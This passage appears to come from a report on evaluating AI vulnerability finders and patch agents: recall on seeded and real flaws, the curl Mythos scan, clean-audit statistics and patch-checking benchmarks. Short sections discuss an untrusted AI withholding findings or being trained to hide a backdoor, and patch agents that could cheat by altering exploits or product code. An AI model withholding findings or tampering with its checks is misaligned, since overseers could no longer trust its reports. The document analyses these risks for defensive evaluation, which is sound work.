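The reasons for individual misses are more useful than the total number of misses. Zhang and colleagues found that systems often missed easy flaws because of ordinary engineering problems. One flaw crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but systems that ran it only once discarded a valid proof of concept. Another flaw was an arithmetic overflow that the usual sanitizer doesn't detect, and only one team handled it. A third project had five separate overflows in a single function, and some systems discarded all but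 one as duplicates. A better language model would have fixed none of these problems, so a recall test has to run the complete system.

The competitors also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 and Zhang and colleagues count 25, but neither count measures recall.

### Measurements of newer systems

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that Aardvark, a security agent that ran on GPT-5 and has since become Codex Security, found 92% of the "known and synthetically-introduced vulnerabilities" in a set of test repositories. This recall figure is the vendor's own claim, and OpenAI gives neither the number of flaws nor their kinds. The 95% interval would be about 74–99% if Aardvark found 23 of 25 flaws, but about 89–94% if it found 460 of 500. Because the figure combines known and synthetic flaws, readers also can't tell whether Aardvark did worse on the known ones.

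Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (May 2026) reports tests of MDASH, a system that runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models. MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a device driver that had never been published, with no false alarms. Microsoft also ran it on old versions of two Windows components, where it rediscovered 96% of 28 confirmed vulnerabilities in one and all seven in the other.

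David and Gervais tested single models in the same month, on six real flaws. Anthropic had said Mythos found some of them, and David and Gervais inferred that it had found the others from Anthropic's public statements and the authorship of the patches. They gave each model the file that contained the flaw, so it didn't have to search the project. GPT-5.5 found two of the six within three attempts at each.

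| Test | Found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| MDASH, planted flaws in a private driver | 21 of 21 | 84–100% |
| MDASH, past flaws in clfs.sys | 27 of 28 | 82–99.9% |
| MDASH, past flaws in tcpip.sys | 7 of 7 | 59–100% |
| GPT-5.5, six flaws linked to Mythos | 2 of 6 | 4–78% |

These results don't contradict each other, because the tests differ so much in difficulty. Microsoft uses the driver to interview security researchers, so a good candidate can presumably find many of its flaws during an interview. David and Gervais's six flaws include the FFmpeg flaw with 65,536 slices and the old OpenBSD flaw, which both went unnoticed for years. No model found either in nine attempts. The flaw that GPT-5.5 found every time was the most direct of the six, a copy into a fixed-size buffer where the code clearly shows that the attacker controls the length.

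Microsoft's past cases are better evidence than its driver because they were real vulnerabilities in heavily reviewed code. But Microsoft had written a plug-in that builds test files for clfs.sys, and MDASH might score lower on a component without one. Microsoft had also designed its agents by studying past CVEs and their patches. If any of the 35 test cases were among them, the score is too high. Microsoft cautions that MDASH may not find future bugs in clfs.sys at the same rate.

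Microsoft also advertises an 88% score for MDASH on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities. The system is given a description of each flaw and must produce an input that triggers it, so the score doesn't measure recall. When MDASH searched the wrong part of the code, the description was usually vague.

The model that David and Gervais call Claude Opus 4.7 found one flaw, once, but the identifier in their paper belongs to Claude Opus 4, which is about a year older. They also limited each stage to fifteen minutes, far less than a serious search would use. Newer models with more time may well do better. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 papers and found that researchers often assess such agents in ways that can't be compared, which is also true of the results here.

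### Whether seeded flaws resemble real ones

Bundt and colleagues made the most direct comparison of seeded and real flaws. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs for more than 83 years of processor time in total. Three of the programs (a file identifier, a database and a network analyser) also contained 50 real bugs with CVEs. Counting one seeded version of each program, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 injected bugs in those three (76%) and none of the 50 real ones.

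Estimating the number of real bugs from the seeded score would have been badly misleading. No real bugs were found, so the formula gives a total of zero.

Bundt and colleagues think the bugs' location may explain the gap. LAVA can place a bug with a known trigger only in code that its sample input reaches, so the injected bugs lie close to the path that ordinary inputs follow. The real bugs were much further from that path. Later versions of LAVA make the bugs harder to trigger, for instance by requiring three values from the input to satisfy an equation, but the injected bugs remained much easier to find than the real ones.

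Language models may not have the same weakness. A model can read a function that no test has ever run, so a bug's distance from the usual route should matter less. Clues in the test code could matter more. Zhang and colleagues mention that a few flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", a convention from hacking contests. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes similar clues in the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of test cases, where a model could guess the kind of flaw without analysing the code. It also cites research in which language models did substantially worse on vulnerabilities from real projects than on synthetic ones. Fuzzers also do worse on real vulnerabilities, but their gap of 76 points is not an estimate of the gap for language models.

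Memorisation is a separate problem that can affect real flaws as much as seeded ones. Public test sets end up in training data. Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, deliberately trained a vulnerability detector on examples from three such sets. DARPA is also releasing the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws, so they will become less useful for testing models trained afterwards.

One way to check for memorisation is to compare a model's scores on flaws published before and after its training data ends. *JavaVulBench* (2026) does this for Java, using a score that combines precision and recall. If the models relied on memorisation, they should score lower on the later flaws. GPT-4o scored 0.49 on the whole test set and 0.53 on the later part, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.44 and 0.48. So memorisation doesn't seem to have inflated these scores much, unless the later flaws happened to be easier.

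A private test set prevents only one of the five types of contamination that Angulo and colleagues distinguish, the direct type, in which the model has trained on the test itself. A new flaw based on a famous CVE may still be familiar to the model. An agent can also come across the answer during the test, for example by searching the web. Whether this happens can vary between runs, so Angulo and colleagues recommend recording it with each score, and they accept "unknown" as an entry.

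Design and logic errors are the largest gap in seeded tests. LAVA inserts only memory corruption, and the AI Cyber Challenge required an input that made the program behave abnormally. A tester can easily seed a missing permission check by deleting one, but a flaw like the one MDASH found in a Windows networking service is much harder to seed. Two parts of that program each treated the same piece of memory as its own, and the mistake was visible only across six files. Some design errors have no faulty line of code. For example, a website that lets users change their e-mail address without a password may work exactly as its developers specified. Seeded tests usually don't measure whether a finder catches flaws like these, and a high score on memory errors doesn't show that it does.

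### What a seeded score can support

A low score on seeded flaws is more informative than a high one. If seeded flaws are generally easier to find than real ones, a finder that misses a third of them will probably miss at least a third of the real ones. A finder that catches every seeded flaw may still miss many real ones, as the fuzzers did.

Seeded tests are also useful for comparing versions of a system. A team that changes its model or instructions can run both versions on the same 50 flaws and see which ones only one version finds. The differences are easier to trust than the totals because both versions face the same unrealistic flaws, although a version could still improve only at spotting what is artificial about them. When a system misses a flaw that the tester knows how to trigger, the team can also trace what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues discovered the problems with sanitizers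 and duplicates this way.

To estimate recall on real flaws, the tester should include some in the test. The best candidates are recent vulnerabilities in the same project that people found by other means and that became public after the model's training ended. If the finder in the worked example caught 45 of 50 seeded flaws but only 10 of 20 such vulnerabilities, 60 would be a better estimate of the total than 33. Even 60 might be too low, since flaws that people have already found may be easier to find than the rest.

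## What a clean AI audit is worth

A maintainer who runs an exploit and sees it work doesn't need to know who or what wrote it. The program is vulnerable even if the exploit came from a careless beginner or a language model that was guessing. A clean report, which lists no vulnerabilities, gives the maintainer nothing to run, so its value depends on what the maintainer knows about the auditor and the code.

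### What the reader has to believe

A clean report is reassuring only if the AI covered the code, can recognise the kinds of flaw that matter, searched hard enough to find them and reported everything it found.

The number of lines analysed can overstate an audit's coverage, because many flaws arise from a combination of features that each look correct on their own. Fort describes curl's remaining vulnerabilities as lying in narrow configurations and subtle interactions. The report on curl that a Mythos user produced in May 2026 listed 178,000 lines of code as analysed. But applications can set 312 options in libcurl, according to Stenberg's release notes for curl 8.22.0 (2026). That makes 48,516 possible pairs and about five million sets of three, so a finder can read every line and still consider very few of these combinations.

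A model can recognize a vulnerability only from information it has or can work out. By May, Stenberg had seen AI report only new instances of familiar kinds of vulnerability in curl.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much effort went into an audit. The May report began by saying that flaws were unlikely in curl's most heavily tested parts, such as its HTTP/1 code, and then listed none there. The expectation was reasonable, but a reader can't tell whether the model searched those parts as hard as the rest.

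Finders may also detect flaws that they don't report. Stenberg saw hardly any false alarms among the ordinary bugs in the May report and presumed that the threshold for certainty was rather high. A high threshold saves maintainers time, but it may also keep real flaws out of the report.

### Delegating the search to an untrusted AI

An organisation can use the findings of an AI that it doesn't trust at all. It runs each PoC in a sealed environment, because the PoC itself might be malicious, and checks the result with an oracle that the organisation controls. It sets aside any finding whose PoC fails. A dishonest model can waste the testers' time this way, but it can't make a sound test detect a flaw that doesn't exist.

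The organisation has no such protection when the same model reports that the code is clean. The organisation can plant flaws and count how many the model reports, which will expose a weak finder or one that doesn't search thoroughly, but not necessarily one that withholds findings. If somebody has trained the model not to report one particular backdoor, it can still report every planted flaw. A second finder from another company offers some protection, as long as the same people can't influence both.

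Whoever publishes the report may also be dishonest. A software company could commission five scans and show its customers only the one that found nothing. Each scan would be genuine, but the customers would draw the wrong conclusion.

### From recall to the number of flaws left

Suppose that programs like this one contain five serious flaws on average, and that the finder catches each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It misses a tenth of them, so 0.5 flaws remain on average once the maintainers have fixed the rest. If the flaws also arise independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, unrelated events. The chance that none remain is then e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 61%. For an expected number of flaws λ and a recall r, the formulas are:

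- Flaws left on average = λ(1 − r)
- Chance that none are left = e<sup>−λ(1 − r)</sup>

| Recall | Flaws left on average, if five are expected | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.15 | 86% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 78% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 8% |

Even at 90% recall, which would be excellent, there is a 39% chance that at least one serious flaw remains.

People usually estimate the expected number of flaws from a project's history, which can be a poor guide. In his weekly e-mail of 12 June 2026, Stenberg predicted that curl would publish more CVEs in six months than in the three years from 2023 to 2025. An estimate of curl's remaining flaws based on those years would have been far too low. If the true average is 20 flaws instead of five, a finder with 90% recall leaves two on average, and the chance that none remain falls to 14%.

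The recall figure has to apply to the program's real flaws, and the fuzzer experiments showed that recall measured on seeded flaws may be far too high.

The chances of finding each flaw are not independent when several flaws share a cause. If all five come from one misunderstanding of a protocol, the finder may recognise all of them or none. The average number left is still 0.5, but there is a 90% chance that none remain and a 10% chance that all five do. This difference matters for a project that could survive one serious flaw but not five.

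The calculation also assumes that every fix works and that nobody changes the code afterwards. curl's developers made 525 commits in the 70 days before the September release, and any of them could have added a flaw.

Under these assumptions, the number of flaws left doesn't depend on how many the finder reported. A finder with 90% recall leaves 0.5 flaws on average, whether it reports nine or none. Readers learn something new from an empty report only if they were already unsure about the code or the finder.

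Suppose a reader is sure of the 90% recall but doesn't know whether the program has one flaw on average, because its developers are careful, or nine, because they are careless. The audit would find nothing about 41% of the time if the developers are careful and 0.03% of the time if they are careless. An empty report is therefore strong evidence that they are careful, in which case only 0.1 flaws remain on average.

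Another reader is sure that such programs have five flaws on average but doesn't know whether the finder's recall is 90% or 10%. A finder with 90% recall would return an empty report about 1% of the time, and one with 10% recall would do so about 61% of the time. If both seemed equally likely beforehand, an empty report makes the odds about 55 to 1 that the finder has the lower recall, and about 4.4 flaws remain on average. When a program probably has flaws, an empty report is mostly evidence that the finder is bad, unless somebody has already measured its recall on similar flaws.

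### Estimates from overlap and repeated runs

There are ways to estimate what a search missed without planting flaws. One is to have two finders search the same version separately and compare their results. Suppose one finds 40 vulnerabilities, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second finder caught 20 of the first finder's 40, which suggests a recall of 50%. If its 30 findings are half of the total, then:

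N ≈ 40 × 30/20 = 60

The finders have reported 50 different vulnerabilities between them, so about ten remain unseen.

This only works if each tool is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the other finds it. In practice, both are likely to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. Suppose the program has another 40 flaws that depend on a timing problem neither model checks for. The two lists wouldn't change, so the estimate would still be 60, but the program would contain 100 flaws. Language models may well share such blind spots, since they learn from much of the same public code and many of the same vulnerability reports. If the tools specialise in different kinds of flaw, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate is too high.

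Published CVEs can't provide the overlap between finders' lists either. Maintainers fix the flaws one finder reports before the next finder starts, so most flaws can't appear on two lists.

Another method runs the same finder repeatedly to estimate the chance that its next finding will be new. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of flaws found exactly once by the total number of findings, including repeats. If twenty runs produce 50 findings and five flaws appear only once, about 10% of further findings should be new.

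That is useful for deciding whether to pay for another run, but it doesn't give the number of flaws left. A 1% chance of finding a new flaw could come from a single flaw that makes up 1% of findings, or from a thousand flaws that each make up one in 100,000.

If n independent runs find nothing, the *rule of three* puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of a finding in the next run at about 3/n. If that chance is p, the chance of n empty runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. After a hundred empty runs, the limit is therefore about 3%, but it applies only to the same finder in the same set-up. A finder that can't recognise permission errors will miss them however many times it runs.

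The rule is more informative about the code if experts review a random sample of it. If they examine 300 randomly chosen functions out of 5,000 and find nothing wrong, at most about 1% of all functions should be faulty, which could still be 50. This assumes the experts would have noticed any flaw in the functions they read.

All these estimates assume that future tests resemble past ones, which doesn't hold for attackers. A billion random videos without a crash would put the chance of a crash per random video below about three in a billion, but someone who knows about FFmpeg's slice counter can make a video that triggers a crash on the first try. Attackers can also run the same scanners as the defenders and concentrate on what those scanners tend to miss. Someone trying to add a backdoor to a project could even keep rewriting the backdoor until the scanner reports nothing.

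### The Mythos scan of curl

curl's maintainers have published enough to show what can follow a nearly clean report. They had been promised direct access to Mythos, but it was slow to arrive, so someone who already had access ran the scan and sent them the report on 6 May 2026. According to the report, several AI agents had read files in parallel, and the main session had checked each candidate against the source code. They had also looked for variants of curl's past vulnerabilities. The list of what they covered included HTTP/2 and the code that reuses connections. The security team confirmed one of the five claimed vulnerabilities.

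In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was mainly marketing. He saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier AI tools, though he allowed that it might be slightly better and that curl was only one project. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were already gone. He didn't take the model's short list of findings as evidence that curl was nearly free of flaws, and more reports arrived while he was drafting the post.

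Over the next five months curl published 52 CVEs in three releases:

| Release | CVEs published | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| 8.21.0, June | 18 | A flaw introduced in March 2001 |
| 8.22.0, 2 September | 10 | Six that AISLE reported after Mythos and Codex Security had nothing more to show |
| 8.23.0, 14 October | 24 | The high-severity HTTP/2 flaw, and 18 flaws from an AISLE audit |

The June count, four medium-severity and 14 low-severity vulnerabilities, comes from SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). The October count comes from AISLE (2026). In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, published the week before that release, Stenberg (2026) expected two fewer. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, including those from before the scan.

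The scan probably didn't miss all of these flaws, because some were likely in code that developers wrote later. It took place between releases 8.20.0 and 8.21.0. According to curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026), a use-after-free in the handling of HTTP/2 server push affected every version from 7.44.0 to 8.21.0. Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2* (2026) reports that the high-severity flaw in HTTP/2 uploads affected versions 8.12.0 to 8.22.0. Both flaws were in the releases before and after the scan, so later changes to the code don't explain why the scan missed them.

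Two more flaws were almost certainly there. curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) describes another HTTP/2 use-after-free, which was in versions 7.88.0 to 8.20.0. The flaw from 2001, which AISLE found, involves the reuse of connections that identify the client by a certificate, and could let someone bypass authentication.

If all four were in the scanned code, the scan found at most one of five vulnerabilities, a recall of 20% or less. Any other flaw it missed would lower it further. The scan reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but curl contained at least two at the time and probably three. The report listed HTTP/2 and connection reuse as covered, so the model apparently read the relevant code without recognising the flaws.

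These vulnerabilities weren't easy to spot. CVE-2026-10536 appears only when an application sets a curl option that is extremely rarely used. A sanitizer then reports it, and a debug build of libcurl stops with an error, but someone has to think to try that option.

These misses don't show that Mythos is worse than its rivals. The May scan was a single initial search, and Stenberg did not publish its computing budget. By contrast, several AISLE engineers had worked on curl for about a year, and AISLE credits its October results partly to product improvements it made in late summer. A security engineer from Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, spent a week on curl in early June and came up with 22 issues, of which the team treated one as a confirmed vulnerability, the same number Mythos found. Anthropic's own OSS-Scanner, a different set-up, later found the HTTP/2 upload flaw that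 the May scan had missed.

AISLE's audit didn't find everything either. Three weeks after curl published it, OSS-Scanner sent the maintainers the batch from which they accepted five more vulnerabilities, although some of those may have been in code added after the audit.

August also showed that a low discovery rate can be a poor guide to what will be found next. When curl reopened its inbox, seven reports arrived in the first week and the team confirmed one, according to Stenberg's weekly e-mail of 8 August 2026. The next week it confirmed no new ones. On 24 August, Mythos and Codex Security were showing nothing more, but by 28 August the number of pending CVEs had risen from three to ten. The low rate had reflected the finders in use at the time, and a better or just different finder was enough to change it. Fort quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, as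 seeing the same with AISLE's reports on Linux.

In May, Stenberg hoped to keep scanning curl with Mythos and other AIs until they stopped finding new problems. That is a sensible way to improve the code, but a single tool finding nothing new is weak evidence that no problems remain.

### What an honest audit report should state

AISLE's audit was the fifth official external audit of curl. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, writes that audits help the project "to prove quality for outsiders to some extent" and check for blind spots. An audit can't support much more than that. AISLE goes further, saying that curl uses its product to "verify that it does not ship new vulnerabilities", but no scan can verify this.

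A more honest clean report on an imaginary image library might read: "We searched only the files in `src/` at commit 4f2a91c, built for Linux with default options. We looked for memory errors that a malicious image could trigger. We ran the finder three times, using 40 hours of computing in total, and discarded findings we could not reproduce. In the same set-up, the finder detected 41 of 50 seeded memory errors and 9 of 20 recent real ones. We did not examine the Windows code, race conditions or the library's dependencies. We found no vulnerabilities."

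Readers can use the version to see when the result has gone out of date, and the scope and exclusions to see whether it applies to the way they use the library. The budget lets them compare this search with another. It should include the model, the instructions and the number of runs, since any of these can change the result. The two recall figures suggest that the finder is much worse at finding real flaws than planted ones. A customer who expected five serious memory errors and applied the recall of 9 out of 20 would calculate that almost three remain on average. Omitting the recall figures would make the report more reassuring without improving its evidence.

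The auditor should also say how many findings it discarded and whether the client commissioned other scans, even if the client would prefer to leave this out of the report. The number of discarded findings shows how strict the filter was, and disclosing other scans makes it harder for the client to publish only the cleanest result.

The May report on curl did some of this well. It covered a specific commit, named the directories, and described its coverage and method at length. But the parts Stenberg published include no budget or measured recall, and without those, the coverage list made the search look more thorough than it turned out to be.

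Legislators face the same problem when they write security requirements. From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to sell digital products without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". No manufacturer could prove that a product has no vulnerabilities, but an inspector can check for known ones by comparing the product's components with public CVE records and looking through the manufacturer's bug reports. "Exploitable" limits the rule to vulnerabilities that an attacker could use under practical conditions. A flaw in a library function that the product never calls would usually not count.

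If this rule had applied in 2026, a router with curl 8.20.0 could have gone on sale in May despite the HTTP/2 upload flaw, because nobody had reported it yet. Selling the same router in November would have been a breach if an attacker could have exploited the flaw through the router's HTTP/2 uploads. A rule about known vulnerabilities could also give manufacturers a reason not to look for them. The Act therefore requires manufacturers to test their products regularly and to fix vulnerabilities found during the support period. A clean scan can help show that a manufacturer looked, especially if the report includes the method used.

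## Checking an AI-written security patch

An AI-written patch comes with two claims. The first is that it stops the reported exploit, which a maintainer can check by running that exploit against the patched program. The second is that it closes the vulnerability, so that no other input can do the same harm through the same mistake. No number of failed attacks can prove the second claim, because it also covers variants of the exploit that nobody has thought of.

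Many automated repair systems treat stopping one exploit as proof that the vulnerability is fixed. They give the model one exploit or crash report, ask for a patch, and accept the patch if that exploit stops working. A patch that blocks only that input can therefore pass.

### A path check that was one character short

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with a human-written patch to plexus-utils, a library used throughout the Maven build system for Java. When unpacking an archive, the library used to combine each entry's name with the destination directory and write the file wherever the resulting path pointed. In a path, `..` means the directory above, so an entry called `../escape.txt` ended up outside the destination directory.

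In 2016 the project added a check. In simplified form, the library now accepted an entry only if this was true:

```
entryPath.startsWith(directoryPath)
```

If the directory is `/tmp/x/target`, the entry `../escape.txt` becomes `/tmp/x/escape.txt`. That path doesn't start with `/tmp/x/target`, so the library rejected it. But `startsWith` compares characters, not directory names. The entry `../target_EVIL/f` becomes `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which does start with those characters, so the library wrote the file into a neighbouring directory.

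The correction came in 2025. The library now rejects an entry when this condition holds:

```
!canonicalFilePath.startsWith(canonicalDirPath + File.separator)
    && !canonicalFilePath.equals(canonicalDirPath)
```

The first line adds a separator (a slash on Linux) to the end of the directory's path, so a longer name that begins the same way doesn't match. The second line makes an exception for the directory itself. Before comparing the paths, the library converts both to a standard form, which resolves `..` and symbolic links.

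| Archive entry | Where it lands | 2016 check | 2025 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `/tmp/x/target/notes.txt` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `../escape.txt` | `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `../target_EVIL/f` | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | Accepts | Rejects |

The remaining flaw was narrower than the original. An attacker had to know the directory's name and could reach only neighbours whose names began with it. That could still matter on a server that unpacks uploads into `site` and keeps copies in `site-backup`. Someone rediscovered the gap, and it received its own CVE about nine and a half years after the first fix.

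### Six checks, from weakest to strongest

1. The exploit works on the original program, fails on the patched one and works again when the tester removes the patch. The last run makes it unlikely that something else, such as a changed setting, stopped the exploit. A test that times out or doesn't build is inconclusive, just as when confirming a report. Counting it as a success would reward a patch for breaking the test.
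2. The project's existing tests still pass. This catches patches that stop the exploit by damaging the program, but only in features that the tests cover.
3. Variants of the exploit fail too. The tester changes the input, reaches the faulty code through other functions and looks for the same mistake in neighbouring code. The choice of variants matters, since a hundred longer chains of `..` would all have failed against the 2016 check.
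4. The patch repairs the cause. Someone works out which rule the program broke, and where, and then reads the patch to see whether the program now keeps that rule. In plexus-utils, the rule is that every unpacked file stays inside the directory.
5. A separate attacker, either a person or another AI agent, tries to break the patched program. Unlike a fixed list of variants, an attacker can study the patch and aim at what it leaves out.
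6. Exploits that the patcher never saw decide whether the patch is good enough. If the attacker finds a bypass and the patcher then blocks it, that bypass is no longer an independent test. Someone else has to write the final exploits and keep them from the patcher.

### Patches that pass the project's tests

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, March 2026) applied the first two checks to 319 patches. One of Google's Gemini Flash models wrote the patches, making five attempts to repair each of 64 known Java vulnerabilities. (The paper gives the version as 2.0 in one place and 3.0 in others.) The model received the vulnerable code and the type of flaw but couldn't run anything.

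Only 79 patches (24.8%) stopped the exploit and passed the project's tests. Another 33 (10.3%) passed the tests but left the program exploitable. Of the rest, 164 did neither, 42 didn't compile, and one stopped the exploit but failed the tests. A maintainer who relied on the project's tests alone would have accepted 112 patches, 29% of which left the program exploitable.

Patches for permission flaws were especially likely to pass the tests but leave the program exploitable, as seven of 20 did. Ordinary tests mostly check that permitted users can do their work, so they easily miss cases where the program should refuse someone.

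Al-Maamari calls the 79 patches fully correct, but they passed only the first two checks, so some may not have fixed the vulnerability. The model was also at a severe disadvantage because it could not run a patch and revise it, as current coding agents can.

### Patches that only guard the crash site

Agents that can run the program now often stop the original exploit, but many of their patches still fail the later checks. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents a PoC and a sanitizer report for each of 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. They chose flaws whose correct fix lies outside the *crash stack*, the chain of unfinished function calls at the moment of the crash, so an agent couldn't find the right place to patch just by reading the sanitizer report.

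They ran each patched program on the original PoC and on fuzzer-generated variants, typically a few dozen per flaw. They also ran the project's own tests and checked that the program's output on harmless inputs matched that of a correctly patched copy. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck in the table are the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, here running on newer models.

| Agent | Model | Stopped the original PoC | Stopped the variants too | Passed every check |
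|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
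| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

On average, the agents stopped the original PoC in 83.1% of tasks but passed every check in only 45.3%. The first check is also a poor way to rank agents. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped far more of the original PoCs than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks. The last column probably understates how well these agents do on ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws with misleading crash reports.

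The most common mistake was adding a check where the program crashed without fixing the cause. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed a later check, 41 had this flaw. For Claude Code, it was 47 of 87.

A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows what such a patch leaves unfixed. mruby compiles a program, then runs the result on a virtual machine. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into an array, and the virtual machine reads them from there. In one kind of assignment, two extra values count towards the 15, so packing should start at 13 ordinary arguments. The compiler started at 14, so with exactly 13, the virtual machine treated a plain value as the address of an array and read memory it shouldn't have.

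mruby's developers corrected the number in the compiler. An AI agent instead made the virtual machine check that the value really was an array, in the function where the crash had happened. The reported crash stopped, but a similar assignment could still cause one through another function that reads arguments. If the first argument happened to be an array, the program didn't crash at all. It took that array for the complete list of arguments and carried on with the wrong values.

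Other agents removed the feature that crashed. For example, Buttercup stopped an overflow in nDPI, a program that identifies network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

Comparing a patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly patched copy also turned out to be a good test of security. Eighteen of Codex's patches failed only that comparison, and when Shen and colleagues read them, they found that none had fixed the vulnerability. A maintainer usually has no correctly patched copy, but can compare with the unpatched program instead. However, a correct patch may change some of the program's output on purpose.

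Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task only increased Codex's score from 59.2% to 61.5%. In a manual review, 7.1% of the Codex patches that had passed every check still left part of the vulnerability's cause in place.

That kind of review can be necessary even after much longer testing. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared Codex with their own agent, Kumushi, which tries to trace a crash to its cause before patching. Both ran on GPT-5.2 and worked on the same 178 flaws. Each patch had to stop the PoC, pass the project's tests and survive the variants generated by 12 hours of fuzzing. 153 of Codex's patches and 152 of Kumushi's passed, so these checks couldn't distinguish the two agents.

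Graduate students experienced in security research then examined the surviving patches without knowing which tool had written them. They judged that 34 of Codex's patches (22%) and 23 of Kumushi's (15%) treated only the symptom. Where both tools had a surviving patch, the students preferred Kumushi's for 68 flaws and Codex's for 39. A symptom fix isn't always exploitable, because the check it adds may happen to lie on every path an attack could take. But the maintainer then has to establish that no attack can bypass the check.

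### Setting an attacker on the patch

P2Patch, published in October 2026, automates the fifth check, the attack on the patched program. An AI agent called the exploiter turns a description of a vulnerability into a working exploit. A second agent, the patcher, changes the program until the exploit fails. The exploiter then looks for a different exploit of the same vulnerability in the patched program. If it finds one, the patcher has to block that as well, and the cycle can run up to four times.

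An ordinary program, rather than either agent, runs the exploits and tests to determine whether each agent has succeeded. It also undoes any change the patcher makes to the exploits and any change the exploiter makes to the product's code, because either agent could otherwise cheat.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tried this on 101 known CVEs, 60 in Java and 41 in C or C++, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles. In 41 runs (41%), the exploiter found a working bypass after the patch had blocked the first exploit. In 15 of those runs, it found a second bypass after the first was repaired, and in four it was still finding new ones when the rounds ran out. The 41% is an upper limit on the share of runs with a truly different bypass, because the program rejected exact repeats but couldn't tell whether a new exploit was an old one in another encoding.

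The other models gave similar results. The exploiter found a bypass in 47% of runs with GLM 5.2, 35% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 31% with GPT-5.6-luna. These rates can't be used to rank the models as patchers, because each model attacked its own patches, so a low rate can come from good patches or a poor attacker. GLM 5.2, for example, had the most bypasses but also the best final patches.

To judge the final patches, the team wrote 324 exploits that the official fixes block and kept them hidden from both agents. Claude Code used the same model as P2Patch and had a single attempt from the same description. Its patches blocked an average of 78.1% of the hidden exploits per vulnerability, compared with 84.7% for P2Patch. The two scored the same on 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities. P2Patch did better on 17 and worse on three, including two for which it delivered no patch. P2Patch cost $2.09 per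 vulnerability, and Claude Code cost $0.45.

The improvement seems to come mainly from the attacks on the patch. Giving the patcher one working exploit raised the average by 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. The rounds of attack added another 3.8 points and didn't lower the score for any vulnerability.

The hidden exploits can also test patches from other systems. Iranmanesh and colleagues ran three published ones, again with Claude Haiku 4.5, on some of the C and C++ flaws and scored the patches that the systems themselves had accepted:

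| System | Patches scored | Blocked every hidden exploit | Blocked some | Blocked none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San2Patch | 28 | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| LoopRepair | 29 | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| PatchAgent | 16 | 12 | 2 | 2 |

Of these 73 accepted patches, 34 left at least one hidden exploit working, including 19 that blocked none. LoopRepair had accepted its patches after testing them with a single crashing input. The three systems worked on different sets of flaws, so the table doesn't show which is best.

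### Real flaws and artificial ones

Memorisation can inflate patching scores too, because most tests use vulnerabilities whose official fixes are public. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) compared 15 real Java flaws with 41 artificial ones, each made by changing the repaired code so that the original failure returned. Eight of the real flaws (53%) were patched by at least one of 14 models, but only ten of the artificial ones (24%) were.

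Memorization of the published fixes could explain the gap, but the comparison is weak. Seventeen of the artificial flaws are versions of two real ones, and no model patched any of the 17. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek R1, which are old by now, and each had one try at a single function.

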